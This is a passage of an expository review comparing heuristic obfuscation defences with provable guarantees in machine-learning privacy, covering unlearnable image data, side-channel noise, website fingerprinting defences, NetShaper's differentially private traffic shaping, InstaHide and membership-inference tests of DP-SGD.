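Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, made what they describe as the first attempt at a guarantee. To apply their measure, (q, η)-learnability, the owner trains a surrogate model on the protected data and then asks how accurate other models with similar parameters could be.

The surrogate in their experiments has about 11 million parameters. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter produces a cloud of models centred on the surrogate. Now let the centre of the cloud move by any distance up to η. The certificate gives an accuracy l such that, wherever the centre moves within that distance,

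Pr[a model drawn from the cloud has clean accuracy ≤ l] ≥ q.

The owner doesn't have to test every possible centre. Moving a Gaussian cloud by η can lower the probability of an event only by a known amount, so the owner can sample around the original surrogate and apply a stricter percentile:

q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ).

With q = 0.9, η = 1 and σ = 0.8, q̄ is about 0.994. If 99.4% of the noisy copies of the surrogate score at most l, then so will at least 90% of the noisy copies of any model within a distance of 1 of the surrogate. Wang, Xue and colleagues used these settings and 1,000 noisy copies to certify an accuracy of 13.7% on CIFAR-10.

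The guarantee does not cover every training method, even though the calculation uses only where the parameters end up and not how the attacker trains. It applies only to models that share the surrogate's architecture and whose parameters are drawn at random from one of these clouds, and even then one draw in ten may exceed the limit. It does not cover models whose parameters lie far from the surrogate's, or any model that the attacker has selected because it performs well.

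The last exclusion is the most serious, because training searches for parameters that work well instead of drawing them at random. Even if nearly every random draw performs badly, training can still find one that performs well. Wang, Xue and colleagues took an ordinary network that had an accuracy of 11.6% after training on their protected pictures, and trained it further on a fifth of the clean training set. Its accuracy rose to 72.4%, and most of the recovery happened within a distance of 1 from its starting point, which is the distance the certificate allows.

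This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the certificate is centred on a surrogate that the owner trained specially to tolerate noise. That surrogate improved only from 10.7% to 13.0% under the same treatment. But an attacker has no reason to start from the owner's surrogate. (The attacker in this test was unusually well supplied with clean pictures, as the researchers acknowledge.)

Wang, Xue and colleagues argue that ordinary training tends to end inside the certified set. They trained ten networks on the protected pictures and found that individual parameters differed between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.01, much less than the noise of 0.25 used in one of their certificates. Across 11 million parameters, however, these differences amount to a distance of about 33 between two networks, while η is at most 1. A typical draw from the cloud is more than 800 from the centre.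 Trained networks are therefore not typical draws, so a percentage that holds for typical draws may not hold for them.

The certified figure also depends on the surrogate the owner chooses. For an earlier type of perturbation, changing how the surrogate was trained raised the figure from 9.0%, which is worse than guessing, to 15.2%. Most loose guarantees err on the safe side by overstating what an attacker can achieve, but this one can understate it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), who include two designers of the certificate, say in *SoK*, a review of 187 works, that it may significantly underestimate the accuracy an attacker can achieve. They add that nobody knows how to make training end in the certified set without controlling the training, in which case the owner wouldn't need to perturb the data.

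### Raising the lowest possible error

In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) try to make the classes in the protected data harder to tell apart by raising its Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on it. Cherubin estimated the Bayes error for network traffic.

The method estimates the error rate of the best possible guess by comparing each picture with all the others, giving the most similar ones the most weight. If cats make up 90% of the weight around a picture, the best guess is "cat", with an estimated 10% chance of being wrong. If perturbations reduce the share of cats to 60%, the estimated chance of error rises to 40%. The method averages these estimates over all pictures and adjusts the pixels in small steps to raise the average. On CIFAR-10, the average rose from 5.7% to 24.5%.

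The theorem guarantees that the estimate will not decrease if the steps are small enough. It does not guarantee a minimum increase or limit an attacker's accuracy. For photographs, the estimate measures similarity using the features of one chosen network, and a different network might separate the same pictures easily. People can still recognise what the pictures show, so the true Bayes error is probably far below 24.5%.

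Even the true Bayes error would describe the wrong task, because it concerns protected pictures and the attacker wants to classify clean ones. A high Bayes error is not enough to protect the data. If somebody randomly changes a quarter of the labels in a clean training set, no classifier can predict much more than 75% of those labels, but a model trained on them may still learn to classify clean pictures well, because most of the labels are right. A high Bayes error is not necessary either. The cat and dog patterns reduce the Bayes error of the protected pictures to zero, since the pattern always reveals the label, but they still ruin a model trained from scratch.

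In their experiments, ordinary training on the protected collection gave 28.1% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for the clean one. Adversarial training raised it to 74.5%, which they report as 21.5 points below training on clean data, and they consider the resulting model largely unusable. Some of that gap probably comes from adversarial training itself, because the comparison is with ordinary training on clean data. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, adversarial training with the usual size of perturbation lowered accuracy by about 11 points even on clean data. The owner can fairly count that loss as part of the protection, but would lose that part if somebody found a way to resist perturbations with less loss of accuracy.

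Whether an accuracy of 74.5% protects anyone depends on what the attacker wants. A company that sells an image classifier with that accuracy can hardly compete with rivals whose models are right 95% of the time, so it may prefer to license clean pictures. But a facial recognition model that named people correctly three times in four would still expose most of them. The people who posted the pictures also couldn't treat 74.5% as a maximum, since it is what one training method achieved. An estimated Bayes error of 24.5% does not limit accuracy on clean pictures to 75.5%.

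### When only some of the pictures are protected

Most owners control only a small part of what an attacker collects. Liu and colleagues found that a network trained on a clean 40% of CIFAR-10 reached 88.6% accuracy, and that adding the other 60% in protected form made almost no difference. Accuracy dropped sharply only when more than 80% of the images were perturbed, which left too few clean images to train a good model anyway.

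They explain this with a short derivation. In each training step, the parameters move according to the average gradient of the clean and protected pictures. If the gradients of the two groups are at right angles, which the researchers assume and then check by experiment, the protected pictures neither help nor hinder learning from the clean ones. When a fraction α of the data is protected, each small step therefore reduces the error on clean pictures 1 − α times as much as a step on clean data alone. With 60% protected, the model learns more slowly but in the same direction.

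The perturbations can still help the owner. In one of their experiments, 45,000 protected pictures were less useful for training a network than 5,000 clean ones, so the attacker gained little from them. That helps an owner whose pictures contain something unavailable elsewhere, but not one who wants to stop models from recognising something as common as dogs. When Liu and colleagues perturbed only one class, accuracy fell mainly on that class. Someone who could protect every picture labelled with their name might therefore benefit, although Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that one unprotected picture could greatly weaken such protection.

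Zhang, Sun and colleagues got a different result with their own perturbations. A network trained on only the clean half of CIFAR-10 reached an accuracy of 91.2%. Adding the other half with an earlier type of perturbation raised accuracy to 92.5%, but adding it with their perturbations lowered it to 69.7%. Their method makes pictures resemble other classes, so the protected half may act like wrongly labelled data and interfere with what the network learns from the clean half. An attacker who can identify the protected pictures can discard them and return to 91.2%. As with Nightshade, that is a success for owners who only want companies not to train on their pictures.

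### A training method nobody has invented yet

A certificate for published pictures must hold for as long as copies exist, so it must cover attackers who retrain with methods that don't exist yet. Differential privacy covers these attackers because no later processing can weaken its guarantee. The proofs for masking also cover them, provided the chip meets their assumptions about noise and independence.

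Wang, Xue and colleagues define a quantity that would meet this requirement, "true learnability", as the highest clean accuracy of any model that a learning algorithm could select after seeing the protected data. But if any algorithm is allowed, this figure is close to 100% for any perturbation, because the attacker may start from a model that learned about cats from other people's pictures. To certify a lower figure, they have to restrict the attacker, so their certificate covers only models whose parameters fall within a particular set. A future method could produce models outside that set. The theorem about Bayes error applies to any attacker but doesn't limit the attacker's accuracy.

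Neither certificate passes the test. A narrower certificate might be possible, for example one that covers only attackers who train a stated architecture from scratch by a stated procedure. It could be useful against companies that scrape pictures and train on them without much thought. But it would not cover pretrained models, which attackers already use, or any later method that learns from what people can still see in the picture.

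## Whether noise can hide a side channel from a trained attacker

Noise is more likely to work in a side channel than in a posted photograph, because a chip's power use or the timing of network packets doesn't have to look right to anyone, and a designer can distort it differently every time. The distortion uses more power, adds delay or requires extra data. But attackers can record noisy signals on their own equipment and train on the recordings. How much that helps them depends on whether the designer has altered the data in a fixed way, added fresh noise, or reshaped the signal so that it depends less on the secret.

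### A fixed substitution on a shared chip

In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) studied FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits customers can rearrange. Suppose two customers share one, and the first runs an image classifier on medical scans. The second uses part of the chip as a sensor that detects the small voltage changes caused by the first customer's calculations.

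The sensor's readings depend on how many 1s are in each pixel's binary value. Black (00000000) has none and white (11111111) has eight. The attacker trains a classifier on pictures in which this count replaces each pixel's brightness, then applies the classifier to pictures reconstructed from the readings.

The defence is a fixed table that swaps each of the 256 possible pixel values for another before the picture reaches the victim's classifier. Every swap changes the number of 1s in the pixel's binary value, and may change its brightness by up to 30, 60 or 90 levels, depending on the setting.

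The table seemed to work in a small test. Etim and colleagues tried seven trained attack models on six high-contrast pictures reconstructed from real measurements. The models identified the content in 16 of 42 attempts without the defence and in 6 of 42 with it. They then repeated the test on 50,000 pictures, calculating the counts of 1s in software instead of measuring them, and most of the effect disappeared. At the smallest setting, the defence reduced the accuracy of an attacker using a network called VGG-19 from 63.6% to 60.6%, while reducing that of the victim's own VGG-19 classifier from 72.4% to 28.5%.

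The victim suffered more because the rule behind the table selects for swaps that change the brightness a lot and the number of 1s only a little. Each swap changes the brightness by nearly the full allowance but the count of 1s by exactly one. The victim's classifier uses only the brightness, while the attacker observes only the count. This is a fault in this particular rule, since neighbouring brightness levels can have very different counts. For example, 127 has seven 1s in binary and 128 has one.

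Retraining is a more general problem, because an attacker can learn any fixed table. At the largest setting, the accuracy of five attack models ranged from 45.5% to 66.6%. Etim and colleagues then trained each of them for three more passes, this time on substituted pictures. All five improved, by between 1.8 and 11.1 percentage points. The biggest gain was for a transformer, which rose from 45.5% to 56.5%. The victim's classifier of the same type managed only 23.5% at that setting, so the eavesdropper could identify more of the pictures than their owner could. (The owner's classifier had not trained on substituted pictures, which might have helped it.)

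At the two smaller settings, the defence had reduced the attackers' accuracy so little that they had hardly anything to regain, and two of the five did slightly worse after retraining. The study is therefore better evidence that this table hid little in the first place than that retraining undid strong protection. Etim and colleagues call the defence a "non-adaptive obfuscation technique".

The attack is also not yet a practical threat to cloud customers. The victim ran only the first layer of an image model, at 25 MHz instead of the usual 100 to 300 MHz, and the large cloud companies still give each of these chips to one customer at a time. These limits would not make a fixed table harder to learn.

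Etim and colleagues conclude that a lasting defence would have to be random or depend on the input, and mention AIAShield as a promising direction. *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks* (Yan, Chang and Zhang, 2023) presents AIAShield, which is designed to stop a neighbour from working out the structure of somebody's neural network. Small oscillating circuits add noise to the power signal, and a surrogate model of the attacker determines how much to add at each moment. In one test, the victim's networks classified pictures with an average accuracy of 60.3%, compared with 42.9% for the attacker's reconstructed versions.

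The noise also misled four attack models that differed from the surrogate. But Yan and colleagues report no test against an attacker retrained on noisy signals. For one of the system's two aims, they use the same noise for every recording with the same label. An attacker might be able to learn that noise pattern, much as the transformer learned the table.

### Noise trained against an attacker

In *Defensive ML*, Nam, Pothukuchi and colleagues (2023) trained a noise generator and an attacker's classifier together, so that each kept adjusting to the other. They then froze the generator and trained new classifiers of seven kinds on fresh recordings that contained its noise. They reported the accuracy of the most successful classifier.

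In one experiment, the attacker read a processor's built-in power meter and tried to tell which of ten programs was running. Without noise, the best classifier was right 91.7% of the time. With noise, the best classifier was right 16.8% of the time, even after training on the noise, compared with 10% for guessing. The computer's average power use rose from 48 to 66 watts with the noise.

A random pattern independent of the running program used more power, 95 watts, and protected less well, at 22.4%. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that in theory it should have leaked less, because it didn't depend on the secret. They suspect that the computer couldn't follow the pattern's large swings exactly, and that its deviations depended on the program and so revealed it.

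In their other experiment, two programs share a computer's memory. One decrypts messages, and its use of memory depends on the key. The attacker runs the other, times its memory requests and tries to infer the key one bit at a time. The generator delays the replies by varying amounts. It held the best retrained attacker to 53.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and slowed a set of demanding programs by 8%. Holding the replies until a constant time had passed gave perfect protection but slowed the programs by 17%.

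Even an accuracy of 53.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, matters because a key usually stays the same for a long time. If an attacker could record the same key bit 1,000 times, and the errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. With a constant delay, the attacker has nothing to average. The option with less overhead might be good enough for a secret that the computer uses once, but it is a poor choice for a long-lived key.

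The noise also has to suit the program. When Nam and colleagues protected one decryption program with a generator trained on another, the best attacker reached 66.1%. They say testing a limited set of classifiers gives a good estimate of how well the noise works against others but does not guarantee a level of security.

### Disguising visits to websites

Experiments on web traffic show that retraining can undo a defence. Rahman and colleagues adapted a standard method of computing image perturbations to network traffic, where a defender can add dummy packets but can't remove real ones. TheDefence cut the accuracy of a leading website fingerprinting attack from 98% to 3%, but accuracy rose back to 97% when the attacker trained on traffic with the same defence.

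The standard method of generating adversarial examples follows the gradient of a surrogate classifier, so its changes are fairly predictable. Mockingbird instead picks visits to other sites at random and adds packets that make the real visit look more like one of them. It may switch to a new target visit along the way, and it stops when the surrogate no longer identifies the site. Two visits to the same page therefore tend to look different.

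Attackers who had trained on Mockingbird's traffic identified the right site between 30% and 62% of the time, depending on the classifier and the set-up. This is far below 97%, but Nam and colleagues point out that guessing among the 95 sites in one of the tests would succeed only about 1% of the time. One classifier's ten best guesses included the right site in 87% to 92% of cases. The defence increased the amount of data sent by 58% to 70%.

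Repeated visits weaken the protection further, though less than one might expect. Rahman and colleagues simulated a user who visits the same site on five days and an attacker who keeps only the sites that appear among the ten best guesses every day. This method left only the right site in 13% to 36% of cases and wrongly eliminated it in 20% to 53%. A better way of combining the visits might identify the site more often, and Rahman and colleagues say Mockingbird gives no assurance against a determined attacker who watches for longer.

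Mockingbird also has to know roughly what a whole visit will look like before the visit starts. Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2020) consider this unrealistic. In *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations*, they compute perturbations that work on live traffic without any knowledge of the packets to come. They report reducing the accuracy of leading fingerprinting attacks by 90% with only 10% more data, but this result is for attackers who have not trained on the perturbed traffic. The paper also presents a countermeasure in which the attacker does train on traffic perturbed by this method, and it worked better than the countermeasures they had borrowed from image classification.

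In *AWA*, Sadeghzadeh, Tajali and Jalili (2020) tested a defence similar to the secret randomness that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggested for photographs. Everybody uses the same program, but each copy picks secret random settings at setup, so it disguises traffic in its own way. An attacker who trained on one copy's output recognised 19.5% of the visits disguised by another. The defence increased the amount of data sent by 22%.

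A more powerful attacker, trained on the output of many copies of AWA, reached 49.1%, although Sadeghzadeh and colleagues had by then raised the extra data to 63%. A second version, which has to know the whole visit in advance, kept the same kind of attacker to 25.9% with 64% more data. Secret randomness clearly helped, but it didn't work like an encryption key. Different copies of AWA produced disguises with enough in common that a larger training set helped the attacker, whereas messages encrypted under other people's keys wouldn't help an attacker learn anything useful about yours.

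### Cheap noise and expensive regularity

*TrapFlow* (Liang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of website fingerprinting defences against the same strong classifier, RF, which is right 99% of the time on ordinary Tor traffic. Some of the results are below.

| Defence | What it does | Extra data | Extra time | RF's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTF-PAD | fills gaps with dummy packets | 26% | none | 98.3% |
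| FRONT | adds random dummy packets, mostly early in the visit | 79% | none | 96.8% |
| RegulaTor | sends packets in surges modelled on a typical page | 37% | 20% | 62.5% |
| Palette | gives each group of sites one common pattern | 123% | 9% | 31.6% |
| Tamaraw | sends packets at fixed intervals | 143% | 28% | 9.6% |
| TrapFlow | plants a misleading pattern | 74% | none | 5.8% |

FRONT adds about twice as much data as RegulaTor but protects much less, so the amount of added traffic is a poor guide to how well a defence works. The two defences that only add dummy packets at random moments hardly affected RF. RF counts packets in short slices of time, and these counts apparently remain informative when dummy packets are mixed with real ones. Delaying real packets to fit a regular pattern works better because it removes information instead of covering it up. With Tamaraw, an attacker can still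 see mainly the total length of the visit, rounded up.

Unlike the other defences in the table, TrapFlow tries to turn retraining against the attacker. It inserts a pattern of dummy packets that the attacker's model learns to associate with one particular site. When the same pattern later appears in visits to other sites, the model misidentifies the site. The unfamiliar pattern may still confuse a model that was never trained on it, though Liang and colleagues expect the protection to be weaker then.

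The trick depends on what the attacker's training data contain. Liang and colleagues let attackers that had already learned the pattern train briefly on a small amount of clean traffic. RF's accuracy then rose from 5.8% to 22.1%, and another classifier's from 3.9% to 28.5%. A revised pattern, which borrows features from real visits to the chosen site, kept both below 10%. These are good results for a defence that causes no delay in simulation, although it roughly doubled the amount of data when run on the real Tor network. But they cover only a few ways of retraining, and nobody has proved a limit on how accurate attackers could become using others.

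### How NetShaper decides what to send

In *NetShaper*, Sabzi, Vora and colleagues (2023) wanted to end this contest with a differential privacy guarantee. Their example is a service that streams medical videos about symptoms, treatments and recovery. The pictures are encrypted, but an internet provider can still see how many bytes pass each second, and these counts vary from video to video.

Sabzi and colleagues built a classifier that identified the right video out of 100 more than 99% of the time. An existing classifier had been right 85% of the time with 20 videos but only 1% of the time with 100, which is no better than guessing. Anybody who had tested the service with only the existing classifier might have concluded that a large catalogue was enough protection.

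NetShaper puts a box at each end of the connection, where the private network meets the internet. The sending box queues outgoing data. At regular intervals (one second in the main video test), it measures the length of the queue and adds fresh Gaussian noise. The result is the number of bytes it will send.

Suppose 0.9 megabytes are waiting. If the noise is plus 0.5 megabytes, the box sends 1.4 megabytes, of which 0.5 are dummy data. Encryption makes the dummy data look like the rest, and the box at the other end discards it. If the noise is minus 0.5, the box sends 0.4 megabytes and the other 0.5 wait. The box drops any data that has waited longer than a set window, here five seconds. Without that rule, a small but steady difference between two videos could build up in the queue until the noise no longer covered it.

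The guarantee applies to pairs of traffic streams instead of pairs of datasets. Sabzi and colleagues count two streams as neighbours if their second-by-second differences add up to at most 2.5 megabytes in any five-second window. They chose that figure because it covers 99% of the differences in their collection. With ε = 1 for each window, an attacker who watches the connection for five seconds can learn very little about which of two neighbouring videos is playing. Post-processing, such as cutting the data into packets or training a new classifier on them, can't weaken the guarantee.

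Keeping ε at 1 over four decisions takes noise with a standard deviation of 18 megabytes, more than ten times the 1.7 megabytes that the box may send per viewer in any second. With a single viewer, the noisy figure would fall between zero and that maximum only about 4% of the time. In nearly all the remaining seconds, the box would send either nothing or as much as it can, almost regardless of the video.

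### How the guarantee weakens during a long video

Most videos last longer than one five-second window. A five-minute video contains 60 windows, and adding up their epsilons gives 60. Sabzi and colleagues use a tighter composition rule, which gives 8.92 for five minutes and 38.8 for an hour.

Suppose an attacker has to choose between two equally likely streams that differ by the full 2.5 megabytes at every decision. With Gaussian noise of this size, the best possible attacker would be right about 55% of the time after one window, about 80% after five minutes, and more than 99% after an hour. Real videos rarely differ so much for so long, so the actual risk is probably lower. Even so, the noise guarantees fairly good protection for a short clip but almost none for a film.

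The 1% of video pairs that differ by more than 2.5 megabytes in a window get weaker protection from the start. For a pair that differs by 5 megabytes, ε doubles for every decision. The requests that viewers send also reveal information, so the total must include their privacy loss.

Defeating today's attackers takes much less noise than providing a meaningful guarantee. Sabzi and colleagues trained both of their classifiers on shaped traffic from 40 videos, and even the better one failed at values of ε up to about 1,000 per window. An ε of 200 needs noise with a standard deviation of less than 0.3 megabytes, a sixtieth of what ε = 1 requires, but they concede that 200 is too large to be a meaningful guarantee.

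An organisation that chose ε = 200 would therefore be using obfuscation, although the program and the proof would be the same as at ε = 1. Its defence would depend on nobody finding a better classifier, and in the medical video example a better classifier took the attacker from 1% to more than 99%. NetShaper can end the arms race between attacks and defences, as Sabzi and colleagues write, but only at settings with enough overhead for the proof to give a meaningful guarantee.

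### Who can afford it

The delay depends mostly on how often the box makes a decision. On a laboratory network with almost no delay of its own, small web responses took an average of 30 milliseconds with a decision every 10 milliseconds, and 77 milliseconds with a decision every 100. More frequent decisions make pages load faster, but each decision loses some privacy, so the noise has to grow to keep the same ε. The shaping would not have interrupted video playback, because every five-second piece arrived well before the previous one finished playing.

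The box needs the same amount of noise for one viewer as for 128, so the extra data per person falls as more people share the connection. Sabzi and colleagues compared NetShaper with Pacer, an earlier system that pads every response to the largest size it could have had. NetShaper added less data than Pacer only with at least 11 simultaneous videos, or more than 40 simultaneous connections for web pages. However, Pacer does not disguise users' requests.

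Sending at a constant rate hides the most, but it used about a thousand times as much extra data as NetShaper. The gap is less striking given that the constant rate had to be high enough for 1,000 users at all times, however few were connected. Constant sending and Pacer both reduced the classifiers to 2.5% accuracy, the same as guessing at random among 40 videos.

A hospital that links two sites could therefore share one noisy connection among many employees with reasonable overhead, whereas someone watching alone at home would bear all of it. NetShaper does not hide which two networks are communicating, and its standard settings also reveal how many connections are active. Hiding that number sharply increases the overhead when few people are connected.

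The proof also assumes that the box always finishes preparing its data within a fixed time. Sabzi and colleagues set this limit from measurements on ordinary desktop computers. They admit that an occasional overrun would break the guarantee, though they think an attacker would find overruns hard to exploit.

### Padding a streamed answer

A simpler defence than NetShaper can be enough when the signal has a small natural maximum. Suppose a chatbot streams its answer one word at a time, with each word in its own encrypted packet. The packet's size then reveals the word's length, and the average length might be a clue to the topic.

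The provider could add a random number of bytes, from 0 to 15, to every packet, or 7.5 on average. If word lengths typically vary by two or three letters around their average, an eavesdropper would need a little over four times as many words to estimate that average as accurately as without the padding. A long answer may easily contain that many words, and a trained model could look for patterns that reveal more than the average does.

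Alternatively, the provider could pad every packet to 16 bytes. If the average word has five letters and none has more than 16, this adds an average of 11 bytes per word, three or four more than noise would. The packet sizes then reveal nothing about word lengths, whatever model the eavesdropper trains, whereas noise just makes the lengths harder to infer. Only the number and timing of the packets can still leak information.

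## What guarantees cost: heuristic privacy defences against differential privacy

A chatbot provider can pad every packet to the same size without making the answers worse, because only an eavesdropper has any use for word lengths. But a model trained on private records is useful only because it depends on them, so hiding them better usually makes it less accurate. Differential privacy can lower a model's accuracy by many percentage points, and researchers have proposed defences that give up its provable guarantee in the hope of keeping the accuracy.

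### InstaHide's repeated encodings

InstaHide's designers hoped to protect privacy with almost no loss of accuracy. With their method, a hospital could publish encoded pictures and let anybody train an ordinary model on them. Each encoding blends two private pictures with some public ones. For their challenge, the designers released 5,000 encodings of 100 private pictures, made with the strongest version, which blends six pictures at a time. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered close copies of all 100. The attack took less than an hour, apparently not counting the time spent training the neural network it uses.

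The random sign flips that follow the blending gave no protection, because they leave the size of each pixel value unchanged. The blending failed for the same reason as the noisy device that an attacker can read many times. A model needs many encodings of each picture to learn well, and the challenge supplied 50 per private picture. The other pictures in a blend act as noise that changes each time, so combining encodings of the same picture largely cancels that noise. InstaHide's designers had claimed that blending more pictures would make an attack require much more computation. Carlini and colleagues found that blending more pictures made their attack work better, because a sum of many unrelated pictures is closer to the simple random noise that averaging removes.

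Publishing each picture only once would not have made the scheme secure. In a test with three public pictures in each blend, an attacker who had the whole public collection identified all three in 69% of cases, and identifying them exposes the private picture.

### What the encoding theorem rules out

Carlini and colleagues proved that no useful encoding can pass a demanding privacy test. They count an encoding as useful if a model trained on it answers a yes-or-no question correctly at least 51% of the time. In the test, the attacker chooses two datasets that differ in only one record, which has the same label in both. The data holder encodes one of the two at random, and the encoding passes if no attacker can do better than chance at guessing which one was encoded.

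Suppose a hospital encodes scans labelled "tumour" or "no tumour", and a second encoded dataset has every label reversed. A model trained on the first will mostly give right answers and one trained on the second will mostly give wrong ones, so an attacker can tell the two encodings apart by training on them. The first dataset can be turned into the second by replacing one record at a time, so at least one replacement must make a difference that the attacker can detect. The proof goes through an intermediate labelling rule so that the old and new records in each step have the same label. With n records there are about 3n steps, and the attacker's edge at the most revealing step is at least about 1/(3n).

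For 50,000 records, that is an advantage of less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Differential privacy permits a far larger one. If ε = 1 for replacing a record, an attacker may guess correctly up to 73% of the time. The theorem also applies to differentially private training, because an "encoding" can be any output, including a finished model. It rules out secrecy as strong as encryption for data that other people can still learn from. It doesn't show that every obfuscation leaks badly, or that an attacker can always rebuild the pictures.

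A stronger theorem covers encodings that, like InstaHide, treat pictures and labels separately. It assumes that models can answer many unrelated questions about an encoded picture, such as whether it shows an animal or was taken indoors. Together the answers describe the picture, so an attacker could use them to tell which of two photographs was encoded. With 50 yes-or-no questions, each answered correctly 80% of the time with independent errors, the attacker would be right in more than 99% of cases. An encoding made for a single question might avoid this, but Carlini and colleagues show that to do so it would have to contain an almost perfect answer to that question, which most real datasets cannot supply.

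### The most exposed picture

Many other defences change how the model trains and publish only the finished model. Their designers usually test them with membership inference and report the average result across a whole dataset. "Name and shame", an absurd defence that exposes only one person, would pass such a test. Aerni and colleagues checked how much the average hides in a real case.

The experiment used 20,000 models trained without any defence, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. The attack was set to wrongly flag only 0.1% of the pictures that a model had not been trained on. Across the collection, it identified 4% of the pictures that had been used in training, but for the most exposed picture it succeeded 99.9% of the time. If that picture were a patient's medical scan, the 4% figure would greatly understate the patient's risk.

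The most exposed pictures were odd, such as a boat on land, an aeroplane without wings, and people labelled "truck". A model can't work out such cases from other examples, so it tends to memorise them.

Training 20,000 models to test each defence would take too much computation, so Aerni and colleagues trained 64 models per defence, with 500 pictures planted at random among their training data, and measured leakage on those pictures alone. The planted pictures had to suit the defence. For instance, a wrongly labelled picture stands out in ordinary training, but not when a method learns its features without labels.

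### Five defences against DP-SGD

They then tested five defences that have no proof covering the finished model, and DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise. In the table, leakage is the share of training pictures the attacker identifies at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy | Leakage, ordinary pictures, standard attack | Leakage, planted pictures, strongest attack |
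|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ordinary training | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | discourages overconfidence and randomises the reported confidence | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | stops the training error from falling too low | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | teaches a student model with answers from models that never saw the record in question | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervision (SimCLR) | learns features without labels | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
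| Self-supervision (MoCo) | the same, by another method | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DFKD | trains a student model on synthetic pictures only | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | clips gradients and adds noise | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | the same | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | the same | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

DFKD leaked more of the planted pictures than any of the other defences except RelaxLoss, even though it looks like the best of the five on the usual test. It trains its student model on synthetic pictures instead of real ones, and some earlier researchers had argued that such methods were private because the synthetic pictures didn't look like the real ones.

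HAMP's low score in the usual test came mostly from confidence masking, which alters a model's reported confidence. An attack that used only the predicted labels partly bypassed this protection. Aerni and colleagues suspect that attacks of the same kind that use more resources would do better.

SELENA's designers proved that its teacher models reveal nothing about a record to someone who queries only that record. But the student model learns from the teachers' answers about every record, and a near-duplicate can pass on what the teachers learned from the original. SELENA leaked 13.8% of the planted, mislabelled pictures when they had no near-duplicates, and 52.7% when near-duplicates were added. Its designers had thought such pairs unlikely in practice, but CIFAR-10 contains some, including two very similar pictures of birds, one of them labelled "airplane". A proof of differential privacy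 covers everything the procedure publishes, so it doesn't have this gap.

At 88% accuracy, DP-SGD leaked about a tenth as much as HAMP, the best of its rivals. At 91% it still leaked far less than any of them. Its advantage disappeared near 92%, where SELENA was more accurate and more private, but SELENA still exposed more than half of the planted pictures, too many for it to be of much use as a defence.

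Earlier papers had found DP-SGD uncompetitive partly because they compared their methods with weak versions of it. None of the five evaluations that Aerni and colleagues examined included a version with more than 80% accuracy. Such papers usually required DP-SGD to have an ε of 8 or less, while their own defences had no guarantee.

### What the noise does without a proof

The two more private versions of DP-SGD in the table had ε above 3,000 and above 100 million. At these values, the bound on membership inference is far too loose to restrict this attacker. DP-SGD with these settings therefore provides no meaningful guarantee against it and is an obfuscation, as NetShaper is at ε = 200.

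It probably worked because clipping limits how much one unusual picture can change the model in any step, and even a little noise hides part of the remaining effect. The calculation of ε assumes the worst possible dataset and an attacker who sees every noisy step, whereas the attackers in this study saw only a finished model trained on fairly ordinary pictures. Aerni and colleagues would like a theory that gives tighter limits under such realistic conditions, but nobody has one yet.

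The measured leakage of 2.7% is not an upper bound. Aerni and colleagues tried three kinds of planted image against DP-SGD and reported the worst result. They knew of no attack on finished DP-SGD models that beats the standard one, but someone may find a stronger attack. They also tested only one dataset of small images.

Even so, the result means that a data holder for whom a meaningful ε is impractical could still use DP-SGD with less noise instead of switching to a different kind of defence. The same software would provide a real guarantee if the data holder later increased the noise, which isn't true of HAMP or DFKD.

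Reducing leakage lowers accuracy, and proving a guarantee lowers it further. Ordinary training reached 94.1%, and DP-SGD lost about six points of that to reduce leakage on the planted pictures to 2.7%. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, by De, Berrada and colleagues, reported 81.4% in 2022, the best published accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra data for a real guarantee of ε = 8. The guarantee therefore lowered accuracy by roughly another seven points, although the two experiments used different networks.

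For those seven points, a data holder gets a proven limit that no future attack can exceed. With Gaussian noise and ε = 8, an attacker could still identify up to about 8% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is more than the 2.7% that Aerni and colleagues measured with much less noise. The proof may be worth seven points for medical records that stay sensitive for decades, but not for a model that a company will replace in six months and whose training data is not sensitive.

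Some of the loss may be unavoidable with any defence. Aerni and colleagues cite a theoretical result that models must memorise some rare examples to do as well as possible on similar cases. A model that behaves as if it had never seen the boat on land will probably also do worse on the next one.

One way to lose less accuracy is to add noise only where the risk is greatest. Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project*, used a membership inference attack to find the most vulnerable CIFAR-10 pictures and gave them extra protection during training. They report reducing the risk at least tenfold while maintaining accuracy. But they used the same attack to find the vulnerable pictures and to measure success, and a different attack might expose different pictures. The standard calculation of ε also doesn't cover noise whose amount depends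 on the private data.

### Defences tested in 2026

Recent studies suggest that static evaluation, which tests a defence against attackers that don't adapt to it, is still common in privacy research. Jain and colleagues, whose adaptive attackers got round the deletion of a tokenizer's most revealing pieces, also tried removing every piece that was rare in the training text. An attacker who ignored the change scored 0.609 and the best adaptive attacker scored 0.761, where guessing scores 0.5. Stricter removal lowered the adaptive score to about 0.59 but required discarding about 115,000 pieces.

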